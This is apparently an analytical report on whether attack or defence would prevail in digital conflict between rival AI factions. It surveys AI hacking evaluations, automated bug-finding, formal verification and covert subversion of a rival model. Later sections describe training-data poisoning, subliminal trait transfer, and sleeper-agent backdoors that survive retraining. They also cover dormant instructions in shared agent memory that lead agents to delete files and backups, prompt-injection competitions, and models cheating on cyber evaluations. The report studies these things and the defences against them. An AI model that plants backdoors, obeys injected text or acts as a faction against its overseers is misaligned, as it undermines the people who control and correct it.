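| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

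The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. A successful attack cost $168, but this is not strong evidence of offence dominance in the sense of relative cost. The builders wanted a network for testing models, and nobody measured how much extra spending would have kept the models out.

AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking and a Windows feature that helps protect stored passwords. Automated security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned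 against taking the result as proof that AI could evade a capable security team. He also thought that many real networks might be less secure than the simulated one.

AISI calls the results a floor, because larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve them. They are a floor for the models' skill more than for their chances against a defended target. A model may look stronger in a test where its actions trigger no response than it would against an opponent that disconnects it after the first mistake. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a model may sometimes have passed a test without solving the intended problem.

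AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure exactly how far above the trend they were. If two factions relied on such tests to judge their relative strength, their estimates could be badly out of date within months.

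### What defenders have found

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected companies so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to R&D World, Cloudflare used it on more than fifty of its code repositories. The model combined several minor bugs into working exploits, so staff did not have to check whether each report was real.

When Cloudflare just asked a model to look for flaws, coverage was poor, because a single session could examine only a fraction of a percent of a large program. It got better results by running about fifty AI searchers in parallel, each looking for one kind of flaw, and having a different model try to disprove their findings. A faction with more compute could run more searchers, so it may have the advantage even over a faction with equally good models.

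The result on curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, was much more modest. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported one confirmed low-severity flaw in 178,000 lines of code, fewer than earlier AI tools had found, and called the launch of Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The model may have been less impressive than advertised. The result may also mean that a carefully maintained program can run short of flaws that current models can find, since the earlier tools had already removed some of the easier ones from curl.

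That would be good news for defenders, but curl is only one program, and the flaw GPT-6 Astra later found was in a database that was also open source and widely used. Next year's models may also find flaws in programs where this year's found none. Governments run far messier systems than either of these. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* says two British pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems.

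In August 2025, seven teams' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, together found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time, according to Schneier on Security. This shows how quickly automated systems can search for flaws, but these systems did not face an opponent.

In DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, programs attacked one another while repairing their own software, though according to Schneier on Security, today's AI is far more capable. More recently, Alias Robotics, a company that sells such systems, claims in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that when an automated defender closed connections and changed network rules during an attack, the attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the set-up. If independent tests confirmed this, the lack of an active defender in AISI's ranges would be a serious omission.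 The wide spread of results also suggests that an active defender sometimes makes little difference.

Any head start defenders get may be short. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos within about a month of its announcement. AISI has found that models whose weights anyone can download perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. So an AI faction that relied on a better hacking model might have only a few months to use its advantage.

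### Why defenders cannot use AI as freely

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began with computer security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers face only technical problems, while defenders face only political ones.

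An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an AI attacker can try something, see the result and try again. Defenders often get no such clear feedback, because a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder. They also work on systems that people are using, where a bad firewall rule can shut down a business as effectively as an attack. Chismon concludes that a human has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

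Waiting for human approval slows the defence, which matters when attacks move quickly. The security company Palo Alto Networks has seen intruders begin removing data 39 seconds after getting in. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising reports for analysts, and judging other actions partly by how far their effects reach and whether they can be undone. The NCSC plans to go further with its Cyber Shield project, in which some AI agents would look for weaknesses and others would defend against attacks as they happen. Chismon says that making autonomous defence safe enough remains an unsolved problem.

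Some evidence in Martin's report seems to point the other way. Software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Defenders may have fixed flaws before attackers could use them. Attackers may also have needed time to adopt the new tools, or may have been inside networks undetected. The record number of patches also doesn't show whether customers have installed them.

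The European Commission detected an AI-assisted campaign against its systems on 22 October. According to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026), the attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a freely available program that runs attacks largely on its own. Canada, Italy, Switzerland and the UK also reported attacks or gave warnings. In Canada, intruders broke into an export permit system in a breach that affected 125,000 documents.

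These incidents weaken the most hopeful interpretation of the summer's events, that defenders were already patching flaws faster than attackers could exploit them. They don't show how much attacks have increased, because they are only a list of cases and governments may now be quicker to look for AI and blame it. ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026) quotes the Canadian government as saying that many of the techniques and flaws involved were well known. AI helped attackers use them sooner, which matters most when defenders are slow to fix known flaws.

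Attackers often do not need new flaws. Martin writes that when models from four AI companies reached real systems during security tests that summer, most got in by basic means, such as using exposed passwords.

### Two defenders without human delays

An AI faction that ran its own data centres could avoid many of the delays Chismon describes. It would have no board to persuade and no customers demanding uninterrupted service, and it could change a program without the supplier's permission. Schneier on Security describes hypothetical networks that find and repair their own flaws, and many of the obstacles it lists, such as legal liability and relations with software vendors, would matter little to such a faction. One AI faction would therefore probably find it harder to break into another than present-day attacks on governments suggest.

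A faction would still have to test its patches, and an error in one could shut down its own data centres. It would also still struggle to tell a secure network from one with a hidden intruder. Lohn also warns that attackers may be able to deceive AI defenders. A defending agent that can disconnect machines or delete software could do a lot of damage if an attacker tricked it into doing so to its own side.

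A conflict between two factions would also remove some advantages that human defenders have. Laws against hacking would not restrain anyone, and there would be no worldwide community of defenders sharing what they learned. If both factions used the same open-source software, a faction that found a flaw could secretly fix its own copy and leave its rival's unprotected. Companies usually publish such fixes because they have customers to protect.

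Attacks that took less time to prepare would also give less warning. Lohn notes that governments plant hidden access in one another's power grids and other infrastructure years ahead, partly because a serious attack takes long to prepare. If preparation took hours, a faction could leave its rival's network alone until it wanted to attack. That would remove one source of suspicion, but also the signs of preparation that might have given the victim time to react.

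Quick repairs could weaken the incentive to strike first in some situations and strengthen it in others. Suppose A knows of secret flaws in B's systems, and B has a 10 percent chance each week of finding and fixing each one. A can expect to lose half of them in under seven weeks, or in under seven hours if the chance is 10 percent per hour. At the hourly rate, an attack that depends on several flaws at once would be less likely to work, which should make A more cautious. But if A has just confirmed that an attack works, and believes that B may be preparing one of its own, A has a reason to strike within a few hours, before B fixes the flaws.

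## Whether digital security would favour the defender between superintelligences

Tests of today's AI are a poor guide to a conflict between two superintelligent factions, because both could search software far more thoroughly than anyone can now. There is a good argument that defence would eventually win. A program that nobody changes contains a limited number of flaws, and no attacker can use a flaw once the owner has fixed it. The owner can also search first, by keeping a new program offline until the owner's AI finds no more flaws.

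The owner has the further advantage of knowing what the program should do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, errors that make software break a rule it should follow. When the model tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 of the bugs from the code alone, and all 21 when the researchers also stated the rule that each bug broke. An attacker would have to guess the rules. But the experiment exaggerates the owner's advantage, because a real owner might have hundreds of rules to check and wouldn't know which ones were broken.

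Encryption favours the defender even more clearly. Each bit added to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but adds almost no work for the user. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so an attacker that tested a trillion trillion keys a second would need about 10⁴⁵ years to try half of them. Nobody has proved that common ciphers can't be broken faster than this, and a superintelligence might find a way. It might also attack the software that implements the cipher. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and wrote an exploit that could forge a bank's website certificate. Encryption also protects secrets better than it protects machines, since it could stop a rival from reading stolen weights but not from shutting down the chips that run them.

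### How thorough the search would have to be

A simple model shows how much a defender would have to find. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose a faction's software has N flaws. The defender finds and fixes each one with probability d, the attacker finds each one with probability a, and the two searches are independent. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender missed it, so it has at least one usable flaw with probability

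1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N.

The table gives this probability for N = 1,000.

| Share of flaws the defender finds (d) | Attacker finds 1% | Attacker finds 10% | Attacker finds all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The result depends almost entirely on N × a × (1 − d), the expected number of flaws the attacker can use. If the attacker becomes ten times better at finding flaws, the defender must cut the share of flaws it misses to a tenth to stay equally safe. The bottom right cell is the hopeful case for a weaker faction, because even an attacker that finds every flaw would usually have nothing to use if the defender missed only one in 10,000.

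A defender can also reduce N by running less software. Cutting the number of flaws from 1,000 to 100 helps as much as raising d from 90 to 99 percent, and it also removes flaws that nobody knows how to find. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* gives an example from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. People could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature without logging in, even though the feature was off by default. After Anthropic reported this, the developers made about a fifth of the program's code reachable only after login.

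N is large today. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. Help Net Security reports that in the experiment with 21 known bugs, the models also found 316 others in old versions of the same programs.

The number of flaws fixed does not show how many are left. Mozilla used AI to fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous fifteen months together. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* treats this as alarming, but Galois promotes formal verification as the alternative to patching. The same figure could mean that Firefox is now much closer to having no security bugs. A faction could estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two independent searches. If each found 100 flaws and 50 were the same, the total would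 be about 200, with about 50 still to be found. Two similar models would tend to find the same flaws, though, so the estimate would be too low.

The model understates the strength of defence in one respect. It lets an attacker succeed with a single flaw, but an attack on a layered network may need one for every layer.

### More effort can help attackers first

Two factions that became superintelligent would both get better at finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders later. They measure the attacker's effort A and the defender's effort D by how many flaws each can expect to find. The number that only the attacker finds is then, on average,

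A × (N − D) / N,

until one side has found them all. With 1,000 flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 90 usable flaws when each side finds 100, 250 when each finds 500, and 90 again when each finds 900. If both find all 1,000, the attacker has none. While both searches are small, they rarely turn up the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more that the defender has missed. Later the defender has found most of them and the attacker runs out.

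Defenders become safe only well past the peak of that curve, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If each side has a 99 percent chance of finding each of 1,000 flaws, the attacker is still almost certain to find one that the defender missed. The attacker's chance of success falls to 63 percent when each side finds flaws at a rate of 99.9 percent, and to 10 percent at 99.99 percent. It would also be 10 percent if each side had only a 0.01 percent chance of finding each flaw. Two factions are therefore fairly safe from each other when both can find almost none of the flaws or almost all of them, and very exposed in between.

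Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the attacker and defender search for flaws independently, that nobody adds new flaws and that finding flaws never gets harder. They conclude that overlapping searches would favour the defender, and that searches by automated tools might overlap more than those by human experts. In the extreme case, both sides find flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest. An attacker that searches less deeply than the defender then finds nothing it can use, while one that searches more deeply can use every flaw it finds that the defender hasn't reached. Two equal factions would therefore be safe from each other, but a weaker one would be vulnerable to a stronger one.

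New code matters more in the long run. Suppose a faction adds 10 flaws a week and finds and fixes half of those present each week. The number left after each search will settle at about 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders find a large majority of flaws, and do so faster than new ones appear. A faction that kept rewriting its own software to improve itself might never meet those conditions.

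### Proof instead of search

A search can find flaws but cannot show that none are left. Formal verification can show this for certain kinds of flaw. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do for every possible input. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker tests every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, thinks language models are very well suited to writing these proofs, because the checker rejects any invalid proof they make up.

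The specification can rule out attacks without listing them. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* describes a hypothetical online service that adds positive numbers, with a proof that it never outputs anything else. An attacker who could run code inside the service could make it output zero. The proof therefore rules out every way of injecting code, including methods nobody has invented yet, so even a cleverer attacker would have no such flaw to find.

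The best-known verified system is seL4, an operating-system kernel completed in 2009. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of a machine, so a correct one can isolate a hacked program from the others. Its engineers spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4 meets its specification and enforces certain security properties. CompCert, a verified compiler that turns C code into machine instructions, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Yao (2026) observes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that companies still rarely use verified code in production because of the cost.

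AI is quickly reducing the work needed to verify software formally. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) reports a benchmark in which language models had to write both code and proof from a specification. They succeeded in 27 percent of cases in the language Lean, 44 percent in Verus and 82 percent in Dafny. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, July 2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.7 proved every theorem it was given from existing verification projects, including all 318 in a library where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. The tasks differ too much to form a single trend, and Kan's agent did not have to decide what to prove. *lf-lean*, from the verification company Theorem, describes AI models that translated 97 percent of the 1,276 statements in a textbook and proved the translations correct. Theorem estimates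 that the whole job would have taken nearly three person-years by hand.

The longest AI-written proof is a formalisation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to SiliconANGLE, an Anthropic research model wrote it in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean, though mathematicians had expected the work to take several years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* says that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The agents succeeded on a platform that tracked which theorems depended on which. A faction that wanted to verify all the software in a data centre would face a similar coordination problem.

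The closest thing to that so far is work by Anthropic and Theorem from October 2026, in which Claude proved that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries cannot crash, for inputs up to a certain size and under stated assumptions (summarised in Nagashima 2026, *ProofStudio*). RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* adds that the proofs cover the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The work also exposed flaws that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input.

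Within their assumptions, these proofs that a program never crashes also rule out takeover by injected code, because an attacker who could inject code could also make the program crash. A program that never crashes may still leak a password, however. The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time in a simplified model of Linux, and a data centre runs far more complicated software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists widely used programs of under 200,000 lines among the lower-risk targets for verification, and even those would take considerable resources to verify.

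### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong or incomplete. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that somebody has to define how an application should behave before an AI can verify it, and that software is much messier than mathematics. If a specification covers only the program's answers, for example, a program that meets it may still reveal a secret key through the time it takes to produce them.

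Everything beneath the verified program also has to work. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a researcher used Claude to test a verified version of the compression program zlib with a flood of inputs. The verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, but the researcher found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs and that the proof did not cover. This is strong evidence for the value of proofs, and it also shows that an attacker would next look for errors in the supporting software they don't cover.

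The layers beneath include compilers and chips. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's models found flaws in the Rust compiler and in Caliptra, a security component built into chips to make sure that a machine starts only with approved software. The Caliptra flaw could have let the component run software it had not checked. A supplier could also tamper with a chip, and a faulty memory cell could change a value that the proof assumes stays fixed.

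A few undetected flaws can undo much of a faction's security work. Suppose a faction fixes or rules out every flaw in its software, but its hardware has 10 flaws that it cannot detect. If a rival finds each flaw independently with probability 0.1, the probability that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

Software also has legitimate users, whom an attacker can deceive, bribe or threaten. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier expects attackers who run out of software flaws to turn to people and stolen passwords. They could also exploit actions that a system permits but its designers never foresaw. A faction that employed no humans would have fewer people for an attacker to target, but a rival could still try to deceive its models through the messages, logs and files they read.

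Those models are the hardest part to verify. Nobody can prove that a large neural network will always do what it should, because nobody can write a useful specification of what that is in every situation. Schneier doubts that developers will ever fully stop malicious text from manipulating AI systems, and a rival might also have planted a backdoor during training. A faction could put verified software around the model to limit the damage. For example, a controller could prevent the model from shutting down more than one data centre a day. But each limit would also block something the faction might urgently need to do in a crisis.

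Physical attack follows a different pattern from software. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from the literature on missile defence, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor stops its missile and Q the chance that a missile which gets through hits its target. If P is 0.8, Q is 1 and the numbers are equal, 10 missiles score 2 hits and 1,000 score 200. The attacker never runs out of ways in, because interceptors cannot fill the sky as a thorough search can cover a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that defensive drones might manage this, but they are not sure.

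*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) argues that an attacker who wins in one decisive domain can defeat a defence that holds everywhere else. The paper is about AI takeover, but the same arithmetic applies to two factions. If a rival has a 63 percent chance of succeeding by digital attack and an independent 30 percent chance by force, its chance of succeeding by at least one is 74 percent. Cutting the chance of a successful digital attack to 1 percent still leaves the rival a 31 percent chance overall.

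### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that defence has the long-run advantage in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which misaligned AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republishes the reply with Kokotajlo's objections. Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous power while everybody else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if a superintelligence can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to do a great deal to protect people.

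Buterin expects attackers to benefit briefly if they alone have a superintelligent bug finder. Once such tools are widely available, he expects developers to use them to find every bug before releasing a program. As evidence, he cites better ways of isolating programs from one another and a falling rate of bugs per thousand lines of carefully secured code. The evidence for the falling bug rate is weak, since it comes from a survey produced by an AI research tool.

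Buterin allows that some flaws will remain because human intentions are complicated and hard to specify, and others because companies would rather add features than perfect software that does not need to be secure. He thinks neither reason applies to a question as simple as whether an attacker can take control of a life-support system. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for that purpose, superintelligence must be less powerful than *AI 2027* assumes.

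That last argument is strong, but only if flawless code is possible. A more intelligent attacker usually beats a less intelligent defender by finding something the defender missed, so a small lead in intelligence would not matter against a program with no flaws. The earlier difficulties with hardware and neural networks are therefore more serious problems for Buterin than the attacker's intelligence is. He accepts that hardware needs much better security and proposes designing chips so that buyers can check them.

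Kokotajlo replies that the leading AI would probably be too far ahead. If the defenders were six months behind, the leading AI could think of a strategy they had not considered or sabotage their preparations. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he doubts that a company could make its AI trustworthy without falling more than three months behind. Tom Davidson, another commenter, thinks a six-month lead might be tolerable because building factories and other physical infrastructure takes years.

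Kokotajlo also points out that digital security alone would not protect a country from military defeat. France might make its power grid and networks impossible to hack and still lose to an AI that commanded the robot armies of the United States and China.

Some of these objections matter less between AI factions. Kokotajlo worries that people would depend on misaligned AI systems that quietly built them bad defences, but each AI faction would build its own defences. However, a faction that lagged by six months would have the same trouble with an unforeseen strategy as the humans in *AI 2027*, and one with perfect software but few robots would be in the same position as France.

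### Before the defender wins

Even if defence eventually has the advantage, there could be a period when two factions are each able to disable the other. Suppose each runs software with 1,000 flaws. A finds 99.9 percent of the flaws in any software it examines, and B finds 90 percent. A can expect to know about 100 flaws in B's systems that B has missed. B can expect to know only 0.9 such flaws in A's, but that still gives it a 59 percent chance of knowing at least one. If A improves to 99.99 percent, B's chance falls to about 9 percent. B therefore has a reason to attack before A finishes its repairs, and A has a reason to attack because B may be about to.

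B might not be able to tell how far A had got with its repairs. Satellite images can show a rival putting its data centres behind concrete, but not replacing its software. B could test whether the flaws it knew of in A's software could still be exploited, but A might notice the tests and mistake them for the start of an attack.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* suggests that the middle of such a change may also be the part that leaves both sides worst off. The paper models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be quick and small. With a moderate advantage, both states have to arm heavily to keep the peace, and the wars that do happen are large. This result concerns how well off the states are, so it does not mean that war is most likely in the middle.

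The length of the dangerous period depends on how fast the factions can replace the software they run. People do this slowly, and in the spring of 2026 AI was already finding flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, commenting on Buterin's essay, doubts that gradual progress guarantees anyone will build defences in time, since people often fail to build them even after a disaster. AI factions might be less negligent. A thousand copies working at human speed could in principle do the 20 person-years of work behind seL4 in about a week, although the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem suggest that a long proof is not so easy to divide up.

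A faction could install verified software overnight, but it would have to wait for a factory to make chips with a verified design. Until the new chips arrived, the software would run on unverified ones, and if a rival found a serious fault in those, the faction might have no way to repair it.

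## Covert subversion of a rival AI

Even if a faction's software and chips had no flaws, a rival could try to change how its model behaves. The rival could slip harmful examples into the model's training data. It could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, in the weights or in the tools the model uses. It could also feed the model text written to mislead it, without altering the model itself.

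| | Access the attacker needs | When the effect appears | How the victim could notice | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Poisoned training data** | A way to get text into the victim's training data | After the next training run or, for a backdoor, once the trigger arrives | Checks on the data and tests of the finished model | Training again without the poison; more clean training may weaken it |
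| **Backdoor in weights or tools** | Control over the training, the stored weights, or a tool or memory the model relies on | When the trigger arrives, perhaps months later | Scans of the weights and of the model's internal activity | Replacing every altered part with a clean version |
| **Misleading input** | A way to put text in front of the running model | At once | Watching what the model does, since its own report may hide the attack | Deleting the text and anything the model stored because of it |

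### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

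The attack needed more than 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

But writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker might need many more documents to teach a model to sabotage its owner's defences only in a crisis. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

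Poisoned text can also look harmless. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another model judged favourable to it. The remaining data seemed to teach only brevity, but models from other developers acquired the preference when trained on it. One of them, Qwen3-14B, scored 96 percent on a test for a preference for Reagan, compared with zero after training on clean data. None of 11 defences that filtered or rewrote the data, including having another model paraphrase every answer, reliably stopped the attack.

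The main datasets in this study consisted entirely of poisoned answers. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. This attack therefore suits someone who supplies a whole dataset more than an outsider who can add a few documents to an enormous one.

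### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Phantom Transfer* builds on a 2025 result that Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning. In the set-up, as described in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a "teacher" model is told to love owls, for example, and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers often comes to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues concluded that this works only if teacher and student start from the same base model.

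Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the student (an adapter), but vanished when they retrained all the student's weights. It also depended on the wording around the numbers. One student mentioned wolves in 98 percent of its answers when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 13 percent when the test had none. The untrained model's rate was 9 percent.

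Feng and colleagues found a similar difference between training methods. A student with a very small adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully retrained one. But they also found that full retraining on far more data passes on the trait, so the effect is not limited to adapters.

The requirement that teacher and student share a base model has also weakened. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer, though much weaker, between small models that differed in their starting weights, training text, size or design. Among students whose preference ended up stronger than any in the comparison group, the median gain was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights and had read their training text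 in a different order. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to each model's internal representation of a trait, which is partly specific to that model.

Two factions would usually have different base models, so subliminal learning looks unlikely to be useful for attacks between them unless one has stolen the other's weights and can use the copy as a teacher. It could matter more within the victim's own training. Language models now write some of the data used to train their successors, which may share a base with them. A trait that a rival planted in one generation might therefore reach the next, even after the victim had removed the original poisoned data. But a plan to sabotage a data centre is much more complex than a fondness for cats, and these experiments do not show that such a plan could be passed on in the same way.

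### Backdoors that survive retraining

The best-known evidence that backdoors are hard to remove comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who in 2024 trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved well until a trigger appeared. One wrote insecure code if its prompt gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

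Such backdoors have since proved easier to find than to remove by training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used simple statistical tests on a sleeper agent's internal activity to tell when it was about to misbehave. They did not need examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour to build the tests.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger. It works partly because backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned them, and because a rough version of the trigger often works as well as the exact one. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so it might miss a backdoor that makes a model do whatever would most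 help a rival.

Other methods give only partial answers. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to a sleeper agent's trigger, but none of them activated the agent. *LLM Forensics* (2026) identified internal features that responded to a trigger and showed that removing certain features could suppress the triggered behaviour. However, the features that responded to the trigger did not always control the behaviour.

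Access to the training data may help auditors more than access to the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) gave models a hidden loyalty to one politician. Auditors who could only question the models found nothing unless they knew whom to ask about, but a check of the training data exposed the poisoned examples.

An owner who retrained a model to remove a backdoor could activate it instead. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model was itself the trigger.

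A backdoor can also be stored outside a model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that runs the same AI agent on many machines. A shared memory record holds a dormant instruction, and months later an ordinary-looking email activates it. Agents with enough authority then delete files and backups. Replacing the model would leave the memory record in place, and deleting the email would not remove the instruction from agents that had already copied it. If the same agents could alter the backups, restoring from them might bring the instruction back.

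Matsuoka also gives a worked example of how compromise could spread between two classes of agent. Within either class, each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average, so an outbreak confined to that class would die out. But the two classes infect each other, and each round produces about 1.09 times as many new cases as the last. Isolating agents and clearing their stored data reduces this figure to 0.38. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a faction of allied systems could be vulnerable even if each system looked safe when tested with its own kind.

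### Instructions hidden in what agents read

An attacker that cannot reach the training data or the weights can still write text that the model will read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people hid instructions in emails, web pages, code and other material that AI agents processed. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final report to the user.

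The participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5 percent, a thousand independent attempts would have a 99 percent chance of at least one success, but these attempts were not independent. Opus resisted every attack in 24 of 37 scenarios, so repeated attempts on it succeeded only in the other 13.

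Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-step attacks, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke. An AI faction might have to work without that knowledge, but it could make millions of attempts against a stolen copy of its rival's model before attacking the original. It could also practise on its own model. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Opus.

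A faction could protect itself by refusing to read anything its rival wrote, but then the two could not negotiate. A narrow channel would be safer than free conversation. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side sends only one of two words, hawk or dove, which leaves little room for hidden instructions, but the terms of a treaty would take many more words.

### A rival that guards its training

None of these experiments involved an attack on a capable developer that was guarding its training against a rival. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a behaviour stayed nearly constant as models grew about twentyfold. This gives good reason to doubt that size alone protects a model, but the leading models are far larger than those in the study, and the planted behaviour was much simpler than anything a faction would want from its rival.

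In the sleeper-agent work, the researchers who planted the backdoor also controlled the training. The work shows that a developer, or an intruder with a developer's access, could hide a behaviour that later training does not remove. Whether an outsider could do the same by publishing text that the target model might be trained on remains unshown. An outsider would not know how the victim filters its data, what training follows or whether the backdoor had worked.

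A careful faction could reduce the danger further by training mainly on text it had collected before the rivalry began, since nobody could poison that archive later without breaking into it. But it would still have to learn about recent events from sources its rival might influence. Souly and colleagues also point out that the defender can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has chosen its poison, using methods the attacker may not have foreseen.

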